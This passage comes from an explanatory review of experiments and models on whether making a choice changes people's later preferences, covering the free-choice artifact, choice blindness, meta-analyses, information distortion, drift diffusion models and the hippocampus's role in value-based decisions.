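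The artifact can be negative, but this is a weaker defense of dissonance research than it seems, because researchers mostly used close pairs, where the artifact is positive. For pairs somewhat further apart, the sign depends on details that researchers can't determine from the ratings. According to Chen and Risen, about a quarter of people typically choose the option they had rated lower. In the poster example, this rate occurs at an initial rating gap of about 1.35 if choices are free of error, and the artifact is then +0.30. If choices are as noisy as ratings, the same rate occurs at a gap of about 2.3, and the artifact is −0.22. Because the same choice rate can occur with an artifact of either sign, researchers have to measure the artifact in each experiment.

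### Moving the choice to the end

Chen and Risen measured the artifact by changing the order of the tasks. One group ranks the options, chooses and ranks again, as usual, while the other ranks twice before choosing. In the second group, the choice can't have caused any change between the two rankings, but it still indicates which option the person preferred. If values are fixed, both groups should show the same spread between the chosen and rejected options, and any excess in the first group is an effect of choosing.

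In one study, 80 people ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had first placed 7th and 9th. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places among people who chose between the first and second rankings, and by 1.75 places among people who chose after both. The difference was not significant, so the artifact could account for most or all of the spread. The traditional comparison drops everyone who chose the lower-ranked print and compares the rest with an entire control group. It gave a significant result on the same data (p = 0.046), so the artifact could have misled a researcher who relied on that comparison.

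That study may have produced little dissonance, because people made twelve choices and received only one of the prints. In the second study, 100 people each knew they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places when the choice could have caused it and about half that, 0.94 places, when the choice came too late to do so. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

Choosing last can change the choice, since people who have ranked the prints twice may know their preferences better. Chen and Risen checked for this and found that choices contradicted the first ranking about equally often in both groups (30% and 28% in the first study).

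A bigger limitation is that the control removes every change that choosing did not cause, including real changes in preference. Suppose someone's mood shifts between the two rankings and the new mood also determines their choice. The print they choose will have moved up in both groups, so the subtraction will cancel the change. It would also cancel the passing cravings that Zylberberg and colleagues modelled. A null result in this design would therefore be evidence against an effect of choosing, but not against values changing for other reasons.

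Chen and Risen tried to show that shifting preferences could not explain all of the movement between rankings. They reasoned that if rankings measured a changing preference perfectly, the first ranking should not help predict the choice once the second was known. They concluded that it did help, but their counts don't support this. All 40 people in the control group had first placed the same print higher, by design. In the second ranking, 31 kept that order, and three of them then chose the other print. The other nine reversed the order, and one of them chose against the new ranking. If the first ranking still carried information, people who reversed the order should have chosen against their second ranking more often than people who kept it, but the rates were 11% and 10%. Nine people are too few to prove anything, but the data are consistent with a good deal of real drift in preferences.

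### Running the ratings backwards

Zylberberg and colleagues compared forward and backward runs of Reval. A similar comparison is possible with ratings and deals with drift better, but it needs pairs that the experimenter formed without looking at the ratings. In the poster example, the chosen item of such a pair is truly better by 1.13 on average, and with fixed values both rounds of ratings show that gap. Selecting only the pairs that were tied in the first round creates an artifact in which the gap grows from 0 to 0.80, while selecting those tied in the second round makes it shrink from 0.80 to 0.

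If choosing raises the value of the chosen item, the growth will be larger than the shrinkage. Random drift won't produce this difference if the choice falls midway between the two rounds, because the choice is then equally closely related to both.

The method depends on people using the scale the same way both times. If they spread their ratings more with practice, every gap will grow and the result will look like an effect of choosing. The standard free-choice experiment also uses mostly pairs matched on the first ratings, which leaves few suitable pairs for the backward comparison.

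### Choices that reveal nothing

Another remedy is to make the choice independent of what the person likes. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations. They told participants that pairs of destinations would flash on the screen too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the one they preferred from each pair. The screen actually flashed a string of meaningless symbols for two milliseconds. After each "choice", it showed two destinations, usually ones the person had rated equally, with a star above the one they had supposedly picked.

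Ratings of the starred destinations rose (p < 0.03), and those of the others did not change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the selection and neither set of ratings changed. Previous preferences can't explain the rise, since people had nothing to choose between. The blind choices between faces described earlier produced the same pattern.

The evidence is thin, though. The spread is the difference between the rise for chosen destinations and the change for rejected ones, and it was not significant on a two-tailed test. The choices were also hypothetical. Even if the effect is real, it can't come from weighing one destination against another, because participants never compared them. People who believe they have just expressed a preference may infer their own taste from it.

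A third approach uses real choices but never asks people to choose between the two items being compared. Alós-Ferrer and co-workers took two items with equal ratings and paired one with a better-rated item and the other with a worse-rated one, so that the first would probably be rejected and the second would probably be chosen. Izuma and Murayama point out that the artifact can return if the researcher drops a set of items whenever one of the choices among them is unexpected. Alós-Ferrer and co-workers still found a significant change when they kept all the items in the analysis, regardless of what people had chosen. This comes close to the coin-toss experiment proposed for snacks, and it is some of the better evidence that being chosen or rejected affects an item's later rating.

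### Being handed the wrong face

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) manipulated what people believed they had chosen. Forty people looked at pairs of photographs and pointed to the more attractive face. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed odd. In the other cases they defended a choice they had not made, which researchers call choice blindness.

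Later, everyone chose again from the same pairs of faces. People repeated their first choice 93% of the time without a swap and 57% of the time after one. At the end, they rated the faces one by one on a 10-point scale. They rated the originally chosen face 1.2 points higher than the other face without a swap, and 0.2 points higher after one.

Since the experimenter decided at random which pairs to swap, the artifact can't explain the difference. Some of it might come from looking longer at the face in one's hand. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues openly gave people either the chosen or the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. Consistency was 88% after looking at the chosen face and 78% after looking at the rejected one, which was not a significant difference. A swap lowered consistency from 83% to 62%. Looking alone could account for up to half of the effect, but the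 sample was too small to say how much it did. The p-values are also somewhat less reliable than they appear, because the analysis treated six choices by the same person as if six people had made them.

The swap led people both to believe they had chosen the other face and to make up reasons for liking it. Johansson and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered.

This result is hard to explain if people simply read out stored values, because a 93% repeat rate suggests a firm preference, yet a card trick overturned nearly half of these choices. It is easier to explain with the Bayesian hybrid, in which people estimate a fixed value from whatever evidence they have. Someone who trusts their own past choices will revise the estimate when given false information about one of them, even if the value itself has not changed.

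### The size of the remaining effect

Researchers compare results across studies with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Izuma and Murayama pooled the four studies they thought had dealt with the artifact properly. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) later pooled 43 such studies in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. The lottery experiment in the last row tested later choices instead of ratings.

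| Source | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier meta-analysis, artifact not removed | 18 studies | d = 0.61 (95% CI 0.55 to 0.66) |
| Izuma and Murayama | 4 studies | d = 0.26 (95% CI 0.10 to 0.42) |
| Enisman and colleagues | 43 studies, 2,191 people | d = 0.40 (95% CI 0.32 to 0.49) |
| Lottery experiment (2021) | 586 people | 6.05 against 6.02 choices out of 8 |

The two corrected estimates are compatible because their intervals overlap, and the larger estimate comes from far more data. Removing the artifact reduces the effect by between a third and slightly more than half. With d = 0.40, a random person who made choices after the first rating and before the second would show more spreading than a random control about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

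Enisman and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their estimate. The studies they pooled were small, averaging about 50 people each, and any flaws in the individual studies' controls also affect the pooled estimate. Still, chance is no longer a reasonable explanation for the results as a whole. Most likely, choosing does change later ratings, but by less than psychologists believed before 2010.

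### The lottery experiment

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, asked whether the effect matters for economists, who infer preferences from choices rather than ratings. They recruited people online in Britain and paid them according to one of their choices, picked at random.

The experiment had eight target lotteries, one of which paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. In the first stage, people were randomly assigned to see each target beside a plainly worse lottery or each target beside a plainly better one, for instance with a top prize 20 pence lower or higher. Anyone who preferred more money would therefore choose all the targets or reject all of them, and the experimenters knew in advance which. In the second stage, each target was paired with a new lottery that was better in some respects and worse in others. For the example above,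 the new lottery paid £3.70 with a probability of 38% and £1.70 otherwise.

If choosing something makes it more attractive, people should have picked the targets more often after choosing them. They picked 6.05 out of 8 on average after choosing them and 6.02 after rejecting them. A separate group seeing the targets for the first time picked 6.06. The main analysis left out 132 people who had taken a plainly worse lottery at least once, but including them made no difference.

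The null result is fairly precise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −3 to +4 percentage points per choice, and a sample of this size would almost certainly have detected an effect of d = 0.40. But half of the second-stage choices were so lopsided that 86% to 98% of people picked the target, which left little room for an effect to appear. In the four closer pairs, people picked the target 60% of the time after choosing it and 58% after rejecting it. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, but a modest effect is still possible where preferences are nearly balanced.

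### How far the results conflict

Giving up a lottery that is worse in every way causes no discomfort, so dissonance theory predicts no preference change. Self-perception theory predicts none either, because taking an extra 20 pence reveals nothing about a person's tastes. The idea that people change their values while weighing one attribute against another also predicts no change, because this choice requires no deliberation. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that they studied only the mere act of choosing, and that the effect of choices with real trade-offs remained to be tested in economic settings.

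Their result does count against the idea that every choice strengthens the preference for the chosen item, however hard the choice was. Reval, read literally, includes such an effect, since it adds the same δ after easy and hard choices. If this effect were real and applied to all goods, the targets should have gained value from being chosen. They didn't, which makes it a little more likely that δ in the snack data reflects either a lasting state of mind or the deliberation that went into close choices. The test was weak, though, because each target was chosen or rejected only once.

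Many of the psychological studies used hypothetical choices, but *Endogenous Formation of Preferences* (Voigt, Murawski and Bode, 2017) gives good reason to doubt that this explains the preference change they found. Hungry people bid for snacks, chose between snacks with similar bids, and bid again. Only some of the snacks were for sale in a real auction after the experiment. To measure the artifact, the researchers had people choose between half of the pairs only after the second round of bids. Bids rose for chosen snacks and fell for rejected ones, but only for snacks that people could actually buy. Real stakes seem to have brought out the effect, perhaps because people bid more carefully when the bids counted.

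The snack and lottery experiments both used real stakes, but the snack choices were close and involved taste, while the first lottery choices were obvious and involved only money. The blind choices don't fit this contrast well, because they required no deliberation, like the first lottery choices, yet ratings still rose. Believing that they have expressed a taste may be enough to raise people's ratings. The blind-choice results may also be partly luck, because the samples were small. An experiment with random assignment, real stakes and close first choices would help settle the matter.

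### How long the change lasts

In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012), people rated 80 holiday destinations, made hypothetical choices between them, and rated them again a few minutes later and two and a half to three years later. When people chose between equally rated destinations, their ratings of the chosen ones rose and were still higher years later. Ratings did not change when a computer had made the selection.

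A lasting spread between the ratings of chosen and rejected destinations does not by itself show that preferences changed. If a person's values are fixed and the choice only revealed which destination they preferred, they will still rate that destination higher three years later. Persistence is therefore evidence of change only if the lasting spread is larger than the artifact alone would produce.

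Sharot and colleagues included a control group that made its choices only about half a year after the last ratings. In the ratings made within minutes, the people who had chosen early showed a larger change than this group. But Izuma and Murayama note that the researchers reported no such difference for the ratings made years later. They also object that a choice made three years later may be noisier. A noisier choice is weaker evidence of what the person originally preferred, just as noise reduced the artifact in the poster example from 0.80 to 0.46, so the artifact is probably larger than this control suggests. Only nine people in each group came back.

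For easy choices, ratings of the chosen destinations had fallen after three years and ratings of the rejected ones had risen. Sharot and colleagues had not predicted this and advised caution. Fixed values produce this pattern when the first ratings are far apart, as in the lower rows of the table for the posters, but the gap should then also have shrunk within minutes.

Other studies, covering much shorter periods, have conflicting results. *When Flexibility Is Stable* summarises two early ones. In the first, spreading between books stayed constant for 30 minutes. In the second, people choosing between jobs showed no spreading at first, leaned towards the rejected job after 4 minutes, favoured the chosen one after 15, and again showed no spreading after 90. Both studies predate the modern controls. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports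 an experiment in Singapore in which swapping the faces had no detectable effect on ratings two weeks later. By contrast, Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people paid to smell an odour before knowing what it was, and still rated such odours as more pleasant a week later. They argue that this has more to do with justifying an expense than with choosing between two options.

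Sharot and colleagues mention a further study in which washing one's hands after a choice was enough to remove the spreading. That result is hard to believe as it stands, because the study used the traditional paradigm. Hand washing might relieve dissonance, but it can't remove the information that a choice gives about what someone already preferred, so some spreading should have remained among people who washed their hands.

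## Finding out whether the change comes before or after the decision

Choosing seems to change later ratings a little even when researchers control for the artifact, but ratings made before and after a choice can't show when the change happened. Suppose someone rates a chocolate bar slightly above an orange, picks the orange, and later rates the orange higher. If their liking changed after the choice, as dissonance theory holds, the choice may still have been a noisy reading of two stored values. If it changed before the choice, the person was no longer comparing the values they had stated, and a DDM that bases its drift rate on the first ratings uses the wrong values.

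A change before the choice would not settle the dispute, because the person might only have worked out more precisely how much they had liked the orange all along. The decision is also hard to time. Researchers can record when someone reports it, but the person may have made it earlier.

### Information distortion

Questioning people while they are still undecided can reveal a change that comes before the decision. *The distortion of information during decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) introduced a method in which people learn about two options one fact at a time. They evaluate each fact and say which option is now ahead before they see the next one. They judge new facts more favourably to the leading option than the facts' merits warrant, which researchers call information distortion.

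A small bias of this kind can decide the outcome. If two facts are worth 1 point each to one apartment and two others are worth 1 point each to a second apartment, an unbiased person ends with a tie. A biased person might shift each evaluation by a quarter of a point towards whichever apartment is ahead. If the facts favouring the first apartment come first, and points for the second count as negative, the evaluations are 1, 1.25, −0.75 and −0.75, and the first apartment wins by 0.75. In the reverse order, the second apartment wins by the same amount.

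*Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reports that changing the order of information typically shifts the share of people who choose an option by 20 to 30 percentage points, even though everyone eventually sees the same information. In choices between gambles, the distortion equaled about 30% of the options' average value. When choosing between two apartments, people even distorted facts that were identical for both, such as a newly renovated interior, and this distortion predicted which apartment they chose.

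Most of the distortion seems to come before the decision. *Predecisional distortion of product information* (Russo, Meloy and Medvec, 1998) found, in two experiments on consumer choice, that distortion before a decision was roughly twice as large as distortion after it. Distortion also appeared when people did not have to choose, because they formed a favourite anyway. In *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences in studies of risky choice*, Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013) removed the questions about which option was ahead from an experiment with 223 people, and final choices did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the questions do not create the favourite.

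These results are hard to reconcile with independent samples, since the evaluation of one fact depends on the facts before it. DeKay argues that sequential sampling models can't explain the results because influence in those models runs only from the information to the options. The DDM with positive feedback could produce the order effect, but it could account for changes in how people rate the facts only if the feedback reached the facts too.

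However, distortion doesn't show that the value has changed. Doctors weighing two diagnoses underrated new evidence for the one they thought less likely, though the patient's illness doesn't depend on which diagnosis the doctor favours. People making choices may likewise misjudge a value that stays fixed. The distortion also disappeared in one experiment where people first studied detailed descriptions of the attributes, so it may be weaker for familiar goods such as snacks.

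### Coherence shifts

A second method is to measure how much people value each attribute before showing them the options. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students to rate features of a job, such as a short commute or a cubicle, and to say how much each kind of feature mattered. The students then compared two offers. One had a short commute and a private office but a low salary and little vacation, and the other had the opposite. The experimenters also put one firm in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area.

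Location largely determined the choice. When the firm with the short commute was in the fun area, 92% of students chose it, compared with 28% when it was in the dull area. After choosing, students rated the chosen job's other features higher than before and the rejected job's lower, a change the researchers call a coherence shift. This shift is hard to explain if values are stable, because good restaurants near the office are no reason to mind a commute less.

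This is strong evidence because location was randomly assigned. But Simon and colleagues compared students by the job they chose, so the artifact may have contributed to the result. Comparing them by the location they were assigned would have removed the artifact.

A second experiment, with 80 other students, tested whether the shift comes before commitment. There was no difference in location. The students read that a corporation might buy one of the firms and cancel its offer, so they should wait before deciding. They rated the features while waiting, then again after they had chosen. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from −1 to 1, with negative numbers favouring the job with the higher salary:

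| Students who chose | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher salary and more vacation | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Short commute and private office | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

In the first group, three quarters of the shift appeared before anyone had committed to a job. In the second group, the total shift was small and not significant. The evidence for an early shift therefore comes from about half of the students, and some of them may have privately decided while waiting.

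These shifts fade. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) repeated the job choice with 28 students and asked for ratings again a week later. On a scale from −5 to 5, ratings favoured the chosen job's features by 0.41 before the offers, 0.95 at the decision and 0.10 after a week. In another experiment, with 82 students, preferences returned to their starting level within 15 minutes.

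The fading helps rule out the artifact, which should not fade if preferences are fixed. But part of the peak may have a simpler explanation. Before the offers and a week later, students rated a cubicle in general, but at the decision they rated a cubicle at a named firm. Students who liked the firm may have rated everything about it generously without changing their minds about cubicles.

### Brain activity and gaze during hard choices

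People choosing between snacks already know the options, and the experimenter gives them no new facts. In *Hard Decisions Shape the Neural Coding of Preferences*, Voigt, Murawski and colleagues (2019) looked for signs that values were about to change while 22 hungry people chose between snacks in a scanner. The participants bid up to $4 for each snack, chose between 60 pairs, bid again, and then chose between 60 more pairs as a control for the artifact. Two thirds of the pairs were hard choices between snacks with nearly equal bids.

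After hard choices that people clearly remembered, the gap between the bids for chosen and rejected snacks grew by 0.38 more than in the control, on the four-dollar scale (p = 0.02). There was no such growth when people correctly guessed what they had chosen. Activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the precuneus during the choice predicted how much bids would later change. The same analysis found no such relationship for the control choices.

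This is weaker evidence about timing than it looks. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags several seconds behind neural activity, and the hard choices took only 1.65 seconds on average, so activity just before the button press is hard to separate from activity just after it. The activity could also reflect how hard the choice was, which might determine how much people adjust their values afterwards. In some brain stimulation studies, disturbing frontal areas after the choice reduced the change in ratings, which suggests that the change comes after the decision. But the stimulation may have weakened a change that people had already made.

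Voigt and colleagues accept that the scans can't show whether the change came first, and rely on eye movements for that. The 15 people with usable recordings looked at the snack they chose for 694 milliseconds and at the other for 635. The longer they looked at the chosen snack relative to the other, the higher their second bid for it. After accounting for the first bid, this effect was 2.49 with a standard error of 1.55, which would not be significant on an ordinary two-tailed test. Fixed values could also explain the effect if people look longer at a snack they already prefer but initially underbid for.

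### Certainty and confidence

Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, tested this less directly. They reasoned that if people rethink their values to make a hard choice, ratings should spread most when people were unsure of their first ratings. The spread should also be larger after choices they feel confident about, because successful rethinking makes the choice easier. Dissonance theory seems to predict a larger spread after less confident choices, since those should leave more discomfort to relieve.

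The study's 123 participants rated 108 sweet snacks twice and said how certain they were of each rating. In one group, 65 people chose between snacks after the first round of ratings and before the second, and the rating gap between chosen and rejected snacks grew by 5.0 points from one round to the next. In the control group, 58 people chose only after both rounds, and the gap still grew by 2.6 points. Choosing could not have caused the control group's increase, so about half of the first group's increase was an artifact. In the first group, the gap grew less when people were more certain of their ratings and more when they were more confident in their choices, as Lee and Daunizeau had predicted.

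The control group showed much the same results, however, even though its choices came too late to affect any rating. The coefficient linking spread to confidence was 0.200 in the first group and 0.156 in the control group, so nearly four fifths of the link was not due to a change caused by choosing. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the link between spread and certainty did not differ significantly between them. The artifact can produce both links, because people choose confidently when they have a clear preference that their first ratings missed, and ratings they are unsure of are likely to be noisier.

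Blind choices between holiday destinations provide a better argument for change before the choice. People had nothing to deliberate about, so any change in their ratings must have come afterwards. Lee and Daunizeau compare the spread after those choices, 0.07, with 0.38 after ordinary choices and 0.11 in a control for the artifact, all from experiments by the same research group. Subtracting the artifact leaves 0.27 for ordinary choices, about four times the blind effect. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways, but like the consumer studies, it suggests that most of the change comes before the decision.

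### Rating snacks while choosing

*Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (Lee and Holyoak, 2023) reports the most direct measurement. All 178 participants rated 100 snacks on a 100-point scale, chose between 50 pairs, and rated the snacks again. During the choices, 118 of them saw a rating slider under each snack. For one group of these participants, the ratings counted as the choice. The other group set both sliders and then clicked on the snack they preferred.

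| Group | Spread while choosing | Spread in the later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | Not measured | 2.1 |
| Sliders, then a click | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Sliders as the choice | 6.5 | 2.2 |

So the ratings had spread apart before people reported a choice, and between half and two thirds of that spread had disappeared by the end of the experiment. Lee and Holyoak suggest that people exaggerate the difference while deciding, which makes the decision easier, and that the exaggeration then fades.

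Noise in the sliders could create much of this pattern. If a snack wins because its slider happened to land too high, the gap will look larger in that round than in the rounds before and after. The gap between the snacks in a pair averaged about 25 points in the first ratings. Snack ratings in Lee and Daunizeau's experiment had a retest correlation of 0.86. If the gaps here were equally reliable, a 25-point gap in the sliders would correspond to an average gap of 21.5 points in either of the other rounds. The ratings would then show a temporary spread of about 3.5 points even if the values were fixed.

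Lee and Holyoak also report that pairs whose ratings spread further apart during the choice came back together more afterwards, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.43. Noise alone would produce a correlation of about −0.5, because any error in the slider ratings that increases the first change decreases the second by the same amount.

Noise does not explain the 2 points that lasted. The researchers had formed the pairs from other people's ratings, which avoids the usual artifact, so if values were fixed, the early and late ratings should agree with the choices equally well. Instead, in the group without sliders, 9% of choices agreed with only the later ratings and 6% with only the first, a difference of about 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.8). This is good evidence that people's estimates changed and that the change was connected with the choice.

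Subtracting 3.5 points of noise from the spread during the choice leaves 0.5 points in one slider group and 3.0 in the other. The lasting change of 2 points is between these figures, so it may well have been complete by the time people reported a choice. But as Lee and Holyoak acknowledge, people could have decided silently and then set the sliders to match. They had time to, since choices took 5.4 seconds with sliders and 1.8 seconds without them. Tracking whether people look back and forth between the snacks and the sliders might help show whether the change or the decision came first.

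### Three models of the spread

Lee and Pezzulo asked whether evidence accumulation could produce the spread without any adjustment afterwards. They used data from 457 people who had rated snacks for overall value, pleasure and nutrition, chosen between pairs, and rated them again. They fitted three models to the choices and response times, each a special case of the next:

1. In the standard DDM, the drift depends on the difference in overall value.
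2. In the multi-attribute DDM, pleasure and nutrition each contribute to the drift with their own weight.
3. In the staggered-start DDM, the two attributes can also begin to contribute at different times.

They then simulated every choice. Since there is no model of how people rate a single snack, they had to infer the final difference in value by dividing the running total at the end of the decision by the time taken and by the constant that converts value into drift. The spread is the inferred difference minus the original one, where each difference is the chosen snack's value minus the other's.

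The last column of the table concerns disparity, which is how much two snacks differ in their mix of attributes, apart from any difference in overall value. Hard choices are those where the two ratings differed by less than the median difference.

| | Spread, hard choices | Spread, easy choices | Took higher-rated snack, hard | Took higher-rated snack, easy | Spread rises with disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
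| People | 0.08 | −0.02 | 76% | 93% | Yes |
| Standard DDM | 0.31 | 0.04 | 66% | 96% | No |
| Multi-attribute DDM | 0.23 | −0.04 | 56% | 84% | Yes |
| Staggered-start DDM | 0.23 | −0.01 | 56% | 84% | Yes |

All three models give more spread after hard choices than after easy ones, and more after fast choices than after slow ones. But these patterns can't show that values changed, because the standard DDM produces them with values that never change. It also gives almost four times as much spread as people showed. This spread comes from how the final difference is calculated. With k, σ and B set to 1, as before, a choice between two equal snacks that takes 1 second ends with a total of 1, which implies a difference of 1 when the true difference is 0. When the true difference is 2, a typical choice takes 0.48 seconds and implies a difference of 2.08, so the spread is only 0.08.

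The effect of disparity is more informative because the standard DDM can't produce it. Lee and Pezzulo explain it by assuming that people neglect some attributes when they first rate a snack, consider them during a hard choice, and keep giving them some weight in later ratings. Their example of the chocolate bar and the orange shows how this works. Let the chocolate score 9 for taste and 2 for health, and the orange 8 and 9, as before. Add a biscuit that scores 8.8 and 1.8. The weights here are invented for illustration:

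| Stage | Weight on taste | Weight on health | Chocolate | Orange | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| During the choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Later rating | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

The orange starts 0.2 behind the chocolate, leads by 3.0 during the choice and is still 1.4 ahead later. The spread halves, from 3.2 at its peak to 1.6 afterwards. The biscuit also starts 0.2 behind the chocolate, but that gap stays the same whatever the weights are, because the biscuit is slightly worse on both attributes. A shift in weights spreads ratings apart only when the snacks differ in their mix of attributes.

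The simulations do not test the assumption. In the multi-attribute DDM, the weights can differ between rating and choosing but stay constant throughout the choice. The staggered-start DDM is the only model in which something changes during the choice, and that change has little effect on the spread. No model produces the later ratings, so the simulations cannot show whether the new weights persist. Both models with attributes also predicted people's choices on hard trials less well than the standard DDM did. The results support the claim that a change in attribute weights during the choice could produce the main patterns, which is weaker than Lee and Pezzulo's conclusion that accumulation can fully explain the spread and makes dissonance unnecessary.

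Fixed values might even explain the effect of disparity. If people misjudge how much health matters to them each time they rate something, both the error and the artifact will be largest for pairs that differ most in health.

### A changed value or a better estimate

A defender of fixed values can say that deliberation changes only the person's estimate of those values, as in the Bayesian hybrid. This explains why later ratings predict choices better than earlier ones, and why the spread is larger after close choices. Lee and Pezzulo object that the gap between such estimates could never shrink or reverse, and that any spread would be noise.

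Both objections fail if the first rating already rests on some evidence. Suppose the diner from earlier, with a prior variance of 1 and evidence with a variance of 1 for each second of thought, thinks about each snack for one second before the first rating and two more seconds during the choice, then picks the snack with the higher estimate and later reports the same estimates. The gap between the two estimates will shrink in 39% of pairs, and the diner will change their mind in 20%. Even so, the chosen snack's estimate will rise relative to the rejected snack's by 0.33 on average, a third of a standard deviation of the true values, although neither snack's value has changed.

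The lasting spread in the snack experiments is therefore compatible with refinement. The job and apartment experiments are harder to explain this way. Learning that an office is near good restaurants provides no evidence about how unpleasant a commute is, and someone who weighs facts properly should reach the same conclusion whatever order the facts come in. Better knowledge of one's own tastes also shouldn't disappear within 15 minutes, unless people forget it. A defender of stored values can call these effects biases in estimating a fixed value, but then deliberation does more than reduce noise. The defender can also point out that the jobs were imaginary, while people have years of experience with snacks.

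Part of the disagreement about the orange is over what counts as a value. If health has a correct weight, perhaps the one the person would settle on after considering everything, then moving from 0.1 to 0.3 may be a step towards it. Otherwise, the person has changed what the orange is worth to them.

An experiment could still test whether the movement looks like learning. A person who makes good use of the evidence can't expect their estimate to move in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. So researchers could randomly pair the orange with something equally tasty but less healthy, or equally healthy but less tasty. If people are only refining their estimates, the pairing should not affect their average later rating of a pear that was not one of the options. If the first pairing makes health count for more, that rating should rise predictably.

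## Testing whether memory supplies the evidence

Ratings seem to move apart during the few seconds people spend choosing, so something about the options must be changing, or at least becoming clearer. When the options are familiar snacks in plain view, any new evidence has to come from the person choosing. Shadlen and Shohamy's proposal that each sample is a retrieved memory would explain where that evidence comes from.

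### Memories as samples

Someone looking at two snacks might recall how many calories one has, remember the last time they ate the other, or imagine eating it later. Comparing them may also prompt new thoughts, such as how fresh each one is if both are equally sweet.

Shadlen and Shohamy compare this to an experiment in which monkeys watched a sequence of shapes and chose between two targets whenever they were ready. Over tens of thousands of trials, the monkeys had learned how much evidence each shape gave for one of the targets. The shapes had no inherent meaning, so the monkeys had to remember what each one stood for. Their choices and response times fit a model in which evidence accumulates to a bound, and neurons in the parietal cortex tracked the running total.

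The experimenters showed the shapes one at a time, but a person choosing a snack could in principle retrieve many memories at once. Shadlen and Shohamy suggest that evidence still has to be added to the total one piece at a time, because the many brain areas that can supply it reach the neurons that hold the total through a small number of connections. They describe this anatomy as speculative. A single retrieval may take only about 100 milliseconds, so a choice that lasts a second or two would involve ten or twenty retrievals.

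Memories also bring up related memories, which could change the drift rate within a single decision. Suppose a person's memories of taste favour an apple over a pear, with a drift of 1, and their memories of health favour the pear, with a drift of −1. If each memory leads to another on the same topic 90% of the time, a topic lasts ten retrievals on average, or about a second. With the settings used earlier, a choice with a drift of 1 takes 0.76 seconds on average, so many choices would end before the topic changed. The person would usually take the apple if taste came to mind first and the pear if health did, even though their memories as a whole favour neither.

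However, evidence that people sample from memory when they choose is not enough to show that they construct their preferences. If they draw memories at random from a fixed collection, the average of that collection is a fixed value, even if they have never worked it out, and a DDM with a constant drift would describe their choices well. The construction view also requires the circumstances of the choice to influence which memories come up.

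### Hippocampal activity during snack choices

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is important for remembering events and imagining future ones. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, 30 people chose between snacks, judged colours and took a memory test in the scanner. In the memory test, they had to tell 100 everyday objects they had rated two days earlier from 100 new ones. Bakkour and colleagues used this test to find the parts of the hippocampus that were more active when people recognised an old object. In those parts, activity rose with response time more steeply for snack choices than for colour judgements.

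Recognising foods might take more memory than looking at dots, but that would raise activity in all snack choices, short or long. The result also held when the researchers compared only trials with similar response times and when they accounted for each choice's difficulty.

The hippocampus could be more active during long choices between snacks without contributing to them. Pictures of food bring back memories whether or not a person needs those memories to choose, while coloured dots mostly don't. The longer the snacks stay on the screen, the more time the person has to reminisce.

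### Choosing with a damaged hippocampus

To test whether the hippocampus contributes, Bakkour and colleagues gave similar tasks to six people with amnesia, who had damage to the hippocampus and the tissue around it, and to 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal IQ. The patients judged colours about as quickly and accurately as the healthy participants. But they took almost twice as long to choose between snacks, and their choices agreed less with their own ratings (p = 0.0008). Their ratings still clearly predicted their choices, so they weren't guessing.

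This counts against the simplest readout model, in which each snack has a stored value. Earlier research suggests that simple links between an object and its value don't depend on the hippocampus. Bakkour and colleagues think the patients kept trying to generate evidence, often failed, and fell back on a cruder sense of how good each snack was. In *Decision Making*, a commentary on the study, Fellows adds that internal evidence presumably includes more than past experiences.

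The DDM helps to narrow down what the damage did. One might expect poor memory simply to make the samples noisier, but with fixed bounds that would make choices faster, because a noisier total reaches a bound sooner. The table shows several possible changes, starting from the earlier settings:

| Change to the model | Chance of taking the better snack (Δv = 1) | Mean decision time (Δv = 1) | Mean decision time (Δv = 0) |
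|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.76 s | 1.00 s |
| Variance of the noise doubled | 73% | 0.46 s | 0.50 s |
| Drift halved | 73% | 0.92 s | 1.00 s |
| Samples arrive half as fast | 88% | 1.52 s | 2.00 s |
| Samples arrive half as fast and each favours the better snack half as much | 73% | 1.85 s | 2.00 s |

Only the last row resembles the patients, who were much slower and less consistent, and whose response times depended less on the difference in ratings. The damage seems to have reduced both the supply of evidence and its quality. Weaker evidence combined with wider bounds would give the same numbers, but only if the patients were more cautious about snacks than about colours.

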